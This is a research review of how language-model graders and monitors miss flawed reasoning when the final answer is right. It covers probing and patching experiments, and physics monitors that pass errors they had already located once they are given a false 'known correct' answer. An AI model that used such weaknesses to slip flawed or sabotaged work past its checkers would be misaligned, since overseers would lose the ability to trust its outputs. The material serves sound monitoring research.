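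GPT-6 Astra gave this solution full marks. It wrote the student's claim as t + 2t = 60, solved it to get t = 20, and checked that 20 trucks and 40 cars make 60. It called the invented principles unnecessary but harmless because the student had also given "sufficient, correct mathematical reasoning". The model supplied the derivation itself, then credited the student with it, much as other models filled in phrases missing from software definitions before accepting them.

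Full marks had some basis, because the student stated in words the condition that t + 2t = 60 expresses, and 20 satisfies it. But the student gave no reason why no other number would work, so the grade was too generous under instructions to grade strictly on the validity of the reasoning.

Sun and colleagues used another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, to classify whether each grader solved the problem first or went through the student's steps, and whether it missed the flaw, explained it away or penalised it. Claude Haiku 5.5 classified GPT-6 Astra's response as going through the steps and explaining the flaw away, so a grader can make this mistake without solving the problem first.

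The researchers report that graders frequently solved the problem first and then overlooked or excused the flaw. However, their instructions to the classifier defined "independent solving" as getting the answer and then glossing over the student's steps, so the definition already includes some of the expected failure. The classifier's labels also matched a human reader's on only 73% to 75% of 100 examples, and for some models it received only a summary of the reasoning.

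### Whether a missing or shuffled step is an error

In another problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The question is how far he rode between stops. The damaged solution correctly gives the distance left after the first stop as 40 miles, then gives the answer as 25 miles without showing the subtraction of 15. DeepSeek-R1 noticed the gap, assumed the student had done the subtraction mentally, and gave full marks, as many teachers would.

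Whether a solution passes can depend on the standard of proof. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a solution that used two facts to reach a conclusion but left out the rule that connects the facts to the conclusion. A formal checker rejected the step because the conclusion does not follow from the two facts alone, but the model judges accepted it. The problem included the rule, so the judges may have filled it in, which is a mistake when checking a formal proof.

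The grading instructions in the main study were clearer about some flaws than others. Of their six examples, one lost two points for having its steps out of order, and another got zero for using facts not in the question. None had a missing step, though the rubric listed "logical leaps" as a reason for a low mark. Graders that accepted shuffled steps therefore went against an explicit example, but those that accepted a missing step may have treated it as too minor to penalise.

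A model can notice a planted flaw and still accept it, as GPT-5.4 did when grading a shuffled solution. The solution gave the total for Monday to Thursday before working out the hours for each day. GPT-5.4 noted that the order was "somewhat scrambled", but found no real logical flaw and gave full marks.

Sun and colleagues gave smaller open models a stricter prompt, which said that a solution with logical gaps or leaps must be marked incorrect even if the answer was right. The models still flagged only 14% to 41% of solutions with missing steps. Prompt wording mattered more in *Critical or Compliant?*, where it raised a judge's detection of omissions from 31% to 79%.

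Missing premises provide a cleaner test, because a solution should not use a number that the question never gave. The open models still accepted between 27% and 37% of solutions with this flaw. Some models may have remembered the original question, since the problems come from widely used benchmarks. The researchers added newer material to reduce this risk, but only the solutions in it were new.

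### How people compared

The human participants were 195 Americans with at least a secondary education. Each solved three problems and graded nine solutions, three from each set, for $10 plus 10 cents per correct response.

| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Solving problems | 80.8% |
| Accepting sound solutions | 83.1% |
| Flagging flawed solutions with wrong answers | 80.3% |
| Flagging flawed solutions with right answers | 74.5% |

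Sun and colleagues emphasise that people were only 6.3 percentage points worse at grading the damaged solutions than at solving problems, and they conclude that people outperform most of the models at grading. The comparison favours people, partly because they saw only grade-school problems, while the models' results also include harder problems, on which the models missed more flaws. It also favours people because they flagged more of the sound solutions, 16.9% compared with at most 9.5% for any model.

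The measure d′ accounts for these false alarms. The ranges below cover the lowest and highest false-alarm rates among the nine models. The last column estimates how many damaged solutions each grader would flag if it raised as many false alarms as people did.

| Grader | Damaged solutions flagged | Sound solutions flagged | d′ | Flagged at a 16.9% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74.5% | 16.9% | 1.6 | 74.5% |
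| o1 | 25.2% | 3.4–9.5% | 0.6–1.2 | 38–58% |
| GPT-5 | 51.6% | 3.4–9.5% | 1.4–1.9 | 65–82% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% | 3.4–9.5% | 2.3–2.8 | 91–97% |

By this measure, people were about as good as GPT-5 at telling damaged solutions from sound ones, and clearly worse than Claude Fable 5. Combining answers from people with different thresholds can slightly understate the typical person's sensitivity, but the models would probably have scored higher if they had graded only the easier problems.

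People seem to have relied less on the final answer than the models did. Their hit rate was only about six points lower when the answer was right, while even the best model's fell by at least 14 points. They did not necessarily read the steps more carefully, though. They got about a fifth of the problems wrong when solving them and missed about a fifth of the flawed solutions with wrong answers, so a right answer may have reassured them less because they could not reliably tell that it was right.

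People could partly distinguish solutions with missing steps from sound ones, as the readers of moral reasoning could. They flagged about half of the solutions with missing steps but only 16.9% of the sound ones, which gives a d′ of about 1. The researchers also describe people as close to chance on missing steps, but this refers only to the 50% hit rate.

### Probing for signs of validity

As a model reads text, each of its layers produces lists of numbers, called activations, which it passes to the next layer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from a weighted sum of these numbers. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, although the model may not use that information.

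Sun and colleagues sorted solutions graded by open models into three groups: sound solutions the model accepted, flawed ones it rejected, and flawed ones it accepted. They trained a probe on only the first two groups, so the model's verdict was correct in every training example. In GPT-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the probe correctly classified about 89% of new examples from those two groups. Its accuracy fell below 50% on the flawed solutions the model had accepted.

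They then trained probes at ten points during the model's written evaluation. For solutions that fooled the model, the probes' estimated chance that the solution was valid began near 50% and rose above 80% just before the verdict. The researchers interpret this as the right answer gradually overriding the model's representation of the flawed reasoning.

A simpler explanation is that the probe may have learned to predict the model's verdict, which always matched the truth in the training examples. Such a probe would fail whenever the model was wrong, and its estimate would rise as the model came closer to accepting the solution. Writing style may also have helped the probe. By a rough calculation from the detection rates, about two-fifths of the flawed solutions that GPT-oss-20B rejected were circular, and these use pompous language that is easy to recognise.

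Another probe, trained on all three groups, addresses part of this concern because its training data included flawed solutions that the model accepted. In GPT-oss-20B, it still classified those solutions about as well as chance, and the researchers conclude that the model's activations for accepted flawed solutions are linearly inseparable from those for sound reasoning. Their results for each type of flaw complicate that conclusion.

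| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B: model / probe | Qwen3-4B: model / probe | Qwen3-235B: model / probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 94% / 97% | 88% / 96% | 100% / 98% |
| Missing premise | 68% / 66% | 63% / 68% | 73% / 78% |
| Shuffled steps | 23% / 84% | 17% / 84% | 50% / 93% |
| Missing step | 41% / 57% | 14% / 66% | 38% / 70% |

Each pair gives the share of flawed solutions that the model flagged and the share that the probe identified. GPT-oss-20B flagged 23% of the shuffled solutions. To reach 84% overall, the probe must have identified at least about 79% of the shuffled solutions the model accepted, even if it also identified every one the model flagged. The near-chance average therefore combines very different results for different flaws.

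When steps are shuffled, the activations clearly show that something is unusual, though perhaps only that the text is out of order. This is consistent with GPT-5.4 mentioning the order without penalising it. The signal is weaker for missing steps and missing premises, where a real failure to detect the flaw is more likely. The table omits the probe's false-alarm rate for each flaw, so it cannot show how well the probe would work as a checker.

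### Swapping in a wrong answer

Because a probe can show only that information is present, Sun and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the information affects the verdict. Activation patching replaces part of a model's internal state with the state from another input and then lets the model continue.

1. They took a flawed solution that the model had accepted because, on their hypothesis, its answer was right.
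2. They made a copy with the same reasoning but added 1 to the final answer, so that 20 became 21.
3. They ran the model on the copy and saved its activations at the answer.
4. They ran it on the original solution, replaced the activations at the answer with the saved ones, and let the model write its evaluation.

| Model | Verdicts flipped, all layers replaced | Verdicts flipped, one layer replaced |
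|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 55.6% | 14.2% |

For the much larger Qwen3-235B, 40% to 46% of verdicts flipped, depending on the type of flaw. Differences between flaw types were not statistically significant in any of the models tested for them.

These results show that the correct answer helps cause the model to accept the solution, but not that it stops the model from noticing the flaw. Replacing the activations in every layer is much like changing the answer in the text, so the model is grading a solution with a wrong answer. A good grader should reject that solution even if all the reasoning is sound.

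In the study's own example, GPT-oss-20B first accepted a circular simplification of an algebraic expression. After patching, it rejected the solution because the student had written 22a⁵ instead of 21a⁵. It had noticed the planted wrong answer but not the circular reasoning. The researchers still classified this response as correctly identifying and penalising the flaw, so the rise in such responses after patching is not good evidence that the models became more careful.

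Patching also left many verdicts unchanged. In one case, GPT-oss-20B still called the answer correct after the researchers changed it from 9 to 10. The solution's text also mentioned a "9-hour commitment", which may have given the model another source for the right answer. A clearer test would remove the final answer and ask graders to name the faulty step. Finding more of the original flaws would show that the answer had been distracting them.

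Which part of training causes the bias is still unknown. Sun and colleagues suspect that training models to reach correct answers teaches them to produce and confirm answers but not to check the steps. They acknowledge that they did not test this. Doing so would require comparing versions of the same model trained with different rewards. The newer Claude Fable 5 does much better than o1 on this test, but that result does not show which change in training was responsible.

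### Models that can add but fail to check the sum

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf et al., 2025) found a more specific mechanism using much simpler problems. It tested four small models on sums of two single-digit numbers, each with a worked solution. A solution might say that 5 + 8 = 16 but conclude that Jane has 13 apples, or get the sum right but conclude that she has 16. The models had to say whether each solution was valid. Three were right on 86% to 99% of the problems, and the fourth on about 60%.

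The researchers estimated how much each connection inside a model affected the verdict, and found that less than 0.1% of the connections were enough to reproduce it. These connections formed a circuit that relied heavily on "consistency heads", components in the lower and middle layers that compare the number in the calculation with the number in the conclusion. The models were therefore mainly checking whether the two numbers matched, which does not show whether either one is right.

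This predicts that a model will accept an error if the solution repeats it. When a solution contained both 5 + 8 = 16 and the matching answer of 16 apples for Jane, all four models had great difficulty detecting the error. One of them, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, correctly judged both the flawed solution and its sound counterpart in only 12.4% of cases. Replacing the activity of six consistency heads with their activity on an inconsistent solution made the model much more likely to detect the error.

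All four models could complete the calculation correctly every time, so inability to find the right sum was not the cause. But the correct result became readable only in the higher layers, after the consistency check had already taken place in lower ones. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this explanation by copying activations from layer 22 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B back into layer 1. The model's accuracy on consistent errors rose by around 81 percentage points, with little loss on other errors.

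This is strong evidence about why these small models failed at single-digit addition, but it may not explain the failures of large reasoning models. A large reasoning model can write down "5 + 8 = 13" and then read it, which makes the result available to every layer. This can get around the gap, but the model still has to compare what it wrote with the student's step as well as with the final answer. GPT-6 Astra wrote out the missing equation in Jeff's problem and still gave the student credit for it.

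Other work has found information inside models that does not appear in their verdicts. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a probe that accurately predicted whether a model's intermediate answers were correct. Using the probe to stop the model once it had a good answer cut the text it generated by 24% without reducing accuracy. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied a model trained on a single number puzzle and found that disabling as few as three attention heads could stop it from verifying its answers.

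In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) could predict from a model's activations whether its trace was correct, but could not use that signal to fix the errors. By contrast, *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) reports correcting faulty reasoning by changing individual internal features. It also reports that errors in different kinds of task leave different patterns, so a probe trained on arithmetic may not detect a flawed argument on another subject.

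Whether probes can improve graders may also depend on the grading task. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 model judges on pairs of answers where the worse one looked better. The judges' verdicts agreed with people's labels 45.6% of the time, while a probe of their activations agreed 84.6% of the time. The probe's agreement fell to 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of features such as length and position. But on two tasks in which judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, as in the study by Sun and colleagues, the probe did no better than the judges' verdicts.

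## Errors that arise naturally in model reasoning

A checker that catches most planted errors can do much worse on the errors a model makes on its own. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a checker that scores a model's answers to questions about a database and withholds those that look unreliable. It withheld every planted error that a simple program could detect and 70–90% of those that needed a model's judgement, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model had produced itself.

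Even that figure may overstate the checker's performance. The checker also withheld between a third and two-fifths of the correct answers that the researchers left unchanged for comparison. If those were typical correct answers, the checker's d′ for real errors was about 0.1 to 0.3. The planted errors came from a checklist that matched the checks, while real errors could be of any kind.

Training on planted errors has a similar limit. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), models learned to correct planted errors in tasks such as multiplication and Sudoku. They did much worse on errors that models produced naturally, with gaps of over 40 percentage points in some cases.

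Whether natural errors are harder to catch than inserted ones also depends on how researchers collect them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to check that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three tries. People found these bugs harder to catch than the study's natural ones, but the natural set included only bugs that a reviewer had already caught. The critic that the researchers trained found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, so reviewers do miss natural errors.

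### Labelling errors in physics solutions

To avoid relying on errors that someone has already noticed, researchers need experts to search every trace, including those that look fine. Yeadon and colleagues did this for most of the 237 physics solutions in their September 2026 study. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had each answered 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark, in numbered steps.

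Physicists looked for the first false step in 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, two models debated the labels for all 237. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed a label, GPT-5.5 challenged it, and Claude chose the final label after also seeing one that GPT-5.5 had produced independently.

The physicists and the models agreed on whether the final answer was right for 95.6% of the solutions they had both labelled, and on whether the reasoning contained an error for 79.3%. When both named a first false step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for random choices. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label.

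Annotators can disagree about which step contains the first error even when they notice the same mistakes. In an example from their instructions, step 2 gives twice the starting height stated in the problem, and step 7 uses a wrong displacement that determines the final answer. The first error is in step 2, but someone working backwards from the wrong answer might stop at step 7. Abandoned attempts, which the rules allow unless they contain a false claim, caused even more disagreement in the pilot.

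Careful labelling is also slow. Labelling 200 solutions to olympiad mathematics problems for *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) took over 500 hours of expert work, or about two and a half hours per solution.

The final physics labels identified 130 sound solutions, 83 with an error and a wrong answer, and 24 right-answer flaws.

### What monitors caught without the answer

Eight monitors read each problem and solution without seeing the correct answer. They had to judge whether the solution contained an error and, if so, identify the first false step.

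| Monitor | Flawed solutions flagged | Sound solutions flagged | Balanced accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.2% | 92.2% | 52.5% | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.6% | 62.0% | 52.8% | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 34.3% | 26.4% | 54.0% | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.8% | 45.7% | 59.5% | 0.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.6% | 16.3% | 63.2% | 0.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.9% | 10.1% | 64.4% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.9% | 17.8% | 79.5% | 1.7 |
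| Claude Fable 5 | 72.6% | 3.9% | 84.4% | 2.4 |

Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than the other models. The researchers limited Kimi K3's reasoning to save money, so its result may understate its ability. They also accidentally consulted Claude Fable 5 about roughly three disputed labels, too few to explain its lead.

Monitors were much worse at finding the error than at noticing that there was one. On average, they named the exact step in 26.1% of flawed solutions. On the 19 solutions where the physicists and the models all picked the same step as the final label, the average was still only 38.2%, so ambiguous labels explain only part of the difficulty.

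Yeadon and colleagues also showed monitors one step at a time, which is closer to the job of a monitor that must stop an agent before it acts. Average balanced accuracy fell from 63.7% to 61.4%, and exact localisation fell to 19.6%. Monitors may have done worse because they lacked the clues that later steps and the conclusion provide. But they also had to judge each step separately, which gave them more chances to raise a false alarm.

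### What the correct answer adds

Benchmarks come with reference answers, which researchers often give to the monitor. Yeadon and colleagues measured the effect by repeating the test with different information about the answer.

| What the monitor saw | Balanced accuracy | Exact step named |
|---|---|---|
| No reference answer | 63.7% | 26.1% |
| The answer, described as unverified | 71.2% | 29.1% |
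| The answer, described as known to be correct | 79.6% | 37.9% |
| The known correct answer, after giving a first verdict without it | 78.3% | 41.8% |

Most of the improvement in detection could have come from comparing final answers. A program that ignored the reasoning and flagged every solution whose final answer differed from the reference would score 88.8%, higher than Claude Fable 5 scored without the reference answer. The program would miss all 24 flaws in solutions with correct final answers.

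Results for the two kinds of flawed solution support this explanation. Telling monitors the correct answer raised their average hit rate on solutions with wrong answers by 29.9 percentage points, to about 95%. Qwen3-32B, which was barely better than guessing without the correct answer, caught 96.2% of these solutions when given it, almost as many as Claude Fable 5 at 98.8%.

For flawed solutions with correct answers, the average hit rate fell from about 52% to 44%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 19.6-point fall to a 3.0-point rise, so the answer may have made no difference, but there is no sign that it helped. Monitors also raised fewer false alarms on sound solutions, so balanced accuracy among solutions with correct answers barely changed, from 58.6% to 59.7%. The monitors had become more willing to accept solutions with the right answer, but hardly better at telling whether the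 reasoning was sound.

Asking monitors for a verdict before showing them the answer did not remove this imbalance. Of the flawed solutions they had initially passed, they flagged 93.8% of those with wrong answers after seeing the answer, but only 18.0% of those with right answers.

With the answer, monitors missed fewer flawed solutions, but the share in which they blamed a step after the first error rose from 20.9% to 34.7%. They may have worked backwards from a wrong conclusion and stopped at the first problem they found, but the experiment does not establish this.

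### False certificates

Solutions with wrong answers may differ in other ways from flawed solutions with right answers, so Yeadon and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the solution stayed the same and only the supposedly correct answer changed. For 82 solutions with wrong answers, they told seven of the monitors that the solution's own answer was known to be correct. For 50 sound solutions, they presented a wrong answer from another model as the correct one.

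| Change in what the monitor was told | Change in share flagged, percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Wrong-answer solutions: false certificate instead of the true answer | −65.9 (−71.1 to −60.2) |
| Wrong-answer solutions: false certificate instead of no answer | −38.9 (−44.7 to −33.3) |
| Sound solutions: false certificate instead of the true answer | +58.0 (+45.1 to +69.9) |

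Monitors, including strong ones, performed worse with a false certificate that matched the solution's conclusion than with no reference answer. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of these solutions without an answer but only 19.2% with the false certificate, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 84.1% to 26.8%.

The monitors also abandoned specific, correct diagnoses. In 177 cases, a monitor had identified the exact step containing the error without seeing an answer. Monitors passed only two of these solutions when told the true answer, but 98 (55.4%) when given the false certificate. This is strong evidence that answer confirmation bias can lead a monitor to pass a solution despite an error it is able to find.

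The effect on sound solutions was almost the opposite. In 82.9% of the new false alarms, the monitor flagged a step in the reasoning rather than the conclusion, so a monitor can give a precise explanation of an error that does not exist.

Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a trustworthy certificate can be rational. In their data, 45% of all solutions contained an error, compared with 16% of those with the right answer, so a monitor given the information that the answer is right should lower its estimate of the chance of an error. It could also reasonably give less weight to its own diagnosis of a difficult physics problem, especially since nothing in the prompt suggested that the certificate might be false.

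This reply justifies some loss of confidence, but a false step is still false when the final answer is correct. The prompt warned that a solution with the right answer could contain an earlier error, and it asked the monitor to find the first one. The experiment shows that a score obtained with a reference answer does not measure how well a monitor checks reasoning by itself. The problem can also arise without deliberate deception, because the researchers judged the benchmark's answer to be wrong or defective for 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed.

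### How serious the right-answer flaws were

In most of the 24 right-answer flaws, the error did little harm to the argument.

| Role of the error | Solutions | Caught without the answer | Caught with the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned or later corrected | 8 | 45% | 36% |
| Side claim the answer did not need | 7 | 45% | 38% |
| Numerical or algebraic slip that did not affect the answer | 7 | 57% | 55% |
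| Failure in the argument for the answer | 2 | 88% | 56% |

In one of the slips, the model put the same wrong factor into two parts of a calculation, and the factor cancelled out. Overlooking this error would not matter to someone who needed only the result, but the formula could mislead someone who reused it elsewhere.

In one of the two serious cases, the model had to count how many values in a particular spectrum lie below 14. It argued that two of the values were identical, but they are about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are below 14, so its count was still correct. A threshold between the two, such as 11.8, would have exposed the mistake.

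Monitors caught the two serious errors more often than the others, but this finding is based on only 16 verdicts on two solutions. The overall result is also uncertain, because there were few cases and the lead author had to settle the label in most of them. None of the models was trying to deceive its monitor, so the study does not measure how often a monitor would catch deliberate sabotage. It also does not test whether omissions are the hardest errors to catch, because only false statements were labeled as errors.

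### Stronger models make less obvious mistakes

How easily a checker catches an error also depends on which model made it. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and language reasoning, then check one another's solutions. They counted a solution as correct if its final answer was correct, so the study does not cover flawed reasoning that reaches a correct answer.

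Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model got wrong at least once in 64 attempts, so problem difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap. The pattern held across all three subjects and for nearly every checker.

Checkers also accepted correct solutions by stronger models slightly more often, so the drop in hit rate probably exaggerates the loss of sensitivity (d′). If false alarms fell from 20% to 5% (invented figures), a drop in hits from 68% to 17% would reduce d′ from about 1.3 to 0.7. That would still be a large loss, but some of the errors would have been missed because checkers were more willing to accept solutions that look competent.

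One explanation is that stronger models make fewer errors that stand out. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to search 98,782 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or facts, and missing final answers. These surface-level errors were less common in solutions from stronger models. A strong model might instead overlook a case early on, then reach a wrong answer through steps that each fit the ones before, like the 20% discount in the notebook example.

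This fits the prediction that checkers miss low-salience errors. But the study did not compare equally obvious errors from weak and strong models, so it cannot show that salience explains the whole difference. A checker might also share a strong model's misconceptions. Incorrect reference answers could exaggerate the pattern too. When the reference is wrong, a strong model is more likely than a weak one to give the correct answer, and a checker that accepts it would seem to have missed an error.

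Checkers rejected correct solutions more often when the problems were harder, but there was no clear trend in how many wrong solutions they caught. Checkers often worked out their own answer for comparison, and on hard problems that answer could be wrong. When GPT-4o rejected correct solutions to hard problems, its own working contained a mistake 39.1% of the time.

Two models that reasoned at length before giving a verdict caught more errors on easier problems, but they still caught fewer errors from stronger models.

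Models that could solve a problem did not always check solutions to it well, just as people in the experiments missed errors despite having the relevant knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved almost all of the easiest mathematics problems, yet their balanced accuracy as checkers on those problems differed by about 10 points.

The results also mean that checking helps most when the original model is not too strong. On one set of fairly easy problems, Gemma 2 27B led the smaller Gemma 2 9B by 10.3 points. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the lead fell to 2.5 points. As models improve, the same checker may therefore remove a smaller share of their mistakes.

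### Later evidence on generator strength

The models in that study are now old, but Pandit and colleagues found a similar pattern a month later with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model wrote solutions to recent olympiad problems and then checked all three sets. Every model caught errors most easily in the solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, which got 4 of its 72 solutions entirely right.

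This is limited support because it comes from only three models. The labelling rule may also have contributed to the result, because it counted every step that relied on an earlier mistake as wrong. A checker that spots the first mistake can easily flag the later ones, so a model that goes wrong early may seem easier to check.

Here too, noticing an error was much easier than locating it. GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 89.7% when judging whole solutions, but 70.6% when it had to name the first wrong step. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 85.7% and 52.5%. Weaker checkers accepted almost every step.

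Some of the natural errors that checkers accepted were omissions. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a proof into cases and left one out. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted both solutions, while the human experts noticed the gaps. These two examples do not establish that checkers miss omissions more often than other natural errors.

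Whether a model catches an error seems to depend on whether it wrote the answer itself, as well as on the writer's strength. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written them. The odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own, after adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how hard each writer's errors were to catch. At those odds, a model that accepted half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of comparable wrong answers of its own.

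Yeadon and colleagues found no consistent preference when Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 checked solutions by models from their own families. However, they had too few cases to detect a difference unless it was at least about 20 points.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that developers should test a checker on errors made by the model it will oversee, because a checker can do well on random errors and still repeatedly miss the kinds that model tends to make. The paper also states that this problem grows as models become stronger, but it cites Zhou and colleagues for that claim and does not independently confirm it.

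A bias towards accepting solutions is common but not universal. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on checkers used in training, describes a model that accepted 33.6% of wrong solutions on one mathematics benchmark and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Another model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The second result came from artificially corrupted solutions, so that model might do worse on errors that arise naturally.

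### Correct verdicts about vulnerable software

Flawed reasoning behind a correct answer matters more when people act on the reasoning as well as the answer. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir et al., 2026) examines models' explanations of security vulnerabilities. Engineers use these explanations to decide what to repair.

In one example, a program frees the memory that holds a record and then tries to log the record's name. A model correctly identifies this use-after-free bug but places it several lines too early, because it relies on an outdated comment and treats the record as already freed by another function. An engineer who trusted the explanation could repair the wrong line. A model judge relies on the same comment and misses the mistake.

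In a study by Hu and colleagues, two security experts reviewed four models' explanations for 64 pairs of functions, each consisting of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. The study reports that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but its detailed results do not support this figure for all four models. Claude Sonnet 5 cited outside knowledge in 44% of its responses, and 61% of those claims were false. The other three models cited outside knowledge in at most 2% of responses and made unverifiable claims in 19–28%. Even if every response with an unverifiable claim had a correct verdict, at most about half of these models' correct verdicts would be affected.

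The models were also right only 46–60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Many of the correct verdicts may therefore have been lucky guesses, which makes flawed explanations unsurprising. In the physics solutions, by contrast, the models answered 65% of the questions correctly and could not easily have guessed the exact answers.

In a larger test, six models wrote their reasoning as structured records that listed the relevant variables, each operation and its effect on memory, and the verdict. A largely automatic audit compared these records with the code and looked for contradictions. It found errors about as often in records with correct verdicts as in those with incorrect ones.

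| Problem flagged by the audit | Correct verdicts | Incorrect verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or invented variables or operations | 51% | 48% |
| Reference to an execution path not listed earlier | 23% | 22% |
| Operation missing from the step-by-step trace | 31% | 31% |
| Wrong change in the state of memory | 39% | 39% |
| Verdict inconsistent with the reasoning | 64% | 59% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that models are often right for the wrong reasons. But the audit's accuracy on natural errors is uncertain because the researchers validated it with mutation testing, which uses planted errors. Its program-based checks flagged at least 91% of the records, judging by how often they and a second method both reported an error. Some flags may reflect careless listing, such as leaving out an execution path, rather than a mistaken belief about the code. False or trivial flags would tend to appear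 equally often with right and wrong verdicts, which could help produce the pattern in the table.

The researchers also report that a model judge reading ordinary explanations missed 86.8% of the cases the audit flagged. Their figures for agreement between the two methods imply a lower rate, about 58% to 78% depending on the judge. Neither rate is a clean measure of missed errors, because the judge and the audit examined different texts, and a model could make a mistake in its structured record that was absent from its ordinary explanation.

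Some of the errors were obvious once the reasoning was in a structured form. In one record, Claude Sonnet 5 set a pointer to null, meaning it pointed to nothing, and used it in the next step. The model then stated that the code had no null-pointer problem. The audit caught the contradiction, but a model judge found no error and praised the analysis for tracing all the relevant paths.

The models also tended to repeat the same mistakes on vulnerable code and its repaired version. Of 777 such pairs, 32.3% had exactly the same set of flagged errors in both versions. All six models wrongly called the same 103 safe functions vulnerable, while only 37 real vulnerabilities escaped all six. This suggests that the models were partly reacting to code that resembled a familiar bug, much as readers accept Moses in place of Noah because the two are similar. When the bug was real, the same habit led to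 the right verdict without sound reasoning.

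## Tests of models checking their own traces

A model may be able to correct an error in its trace, notice that someone else has changed the text, or recognise the trace as its own when shown it later. It can have any of these abilities without the others. For example, if the trace for the notebook problem gives the discount as 20% instead of 25%, the model may correct the figure a few lines later without suspecting that someone changed it, or recognise its own style without finding the mistake.

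### The same error in two places

A model may leave its own mistake uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to fix it, or because it has that knowledge and fails to use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these cases by placing the same wrong answer either at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues, or in the user's message, to which the model writes a fresh reply. In Tsui's example, the planted text gives the answer to 1 + 1 as 3. The model corrected the error in the user's message but ended its own reply without comment.

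Tsui calls the gap between the two versions the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (share right with the error in its own reply) / (share right with the error in the user's message)

A model that reaches the right answer 20% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second has a blind spot of 75%. The figure is negative for a model that does better with errors in its own reply.

The benchmark has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 grade-school mathematics solutions with a planted error, and 448 harder solutions with mistakes a language model actually made. Fourteen open models that do not reason at length before answering had an average blind spot of 64.5%. The table gives results on the harder solutions for seven of these models and for two Claude models Tsui tested separately.

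| Model | Right, error in user's message | Right, error in own reply | Blind spot | Right, own reply plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 71.0% | 45.5% | 36% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.5% | 47.5% | 39% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.2% | 15.4% | 75% | 43.8% |
| Phi-4 | 71.4% | 9.2% | 87% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 75.4% | 8.3% | 89% | 52.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.1% | 2.0% | 89% | 19.4% |
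| Mistral Small 24B | 49.6% | 1.6% | 97% | 27.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 38.2% | 8.0% | 79% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.7% | 57.6% | 34% | – |

Lack of knowledge cannot explain these gaps, because the problem and the error are the same in both versions. But the model has more opportunity to correct an error in a user's message, which calls for a reply, than one in its own reply, which can end once it contains an answer. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4 had its largest blind spot, 57%, on the trivial questions, even though it got 99.7% of them right when the error was in the user's message. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of who supposedly wrote the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

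A correct final answer doesn't prove that the model noticed the error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes self-correction from silent bypass, in which a model reaches the right answer without acknowledging the planted error. In that study, models corrected the error unprompted in 27% of continuations.

### Adding "Wait"

Tsui also added "Wait" after the error in the model's own reply, which cut the average blind spot by 89.3% with no further training. Across the fourteen models, average accuracy rose from 50% to 96% on the trivial questions, from 18% to 80% on the grade-school problems and from 20% to 50% on the harder ones. Adding "But" or "However" also helped, though less.

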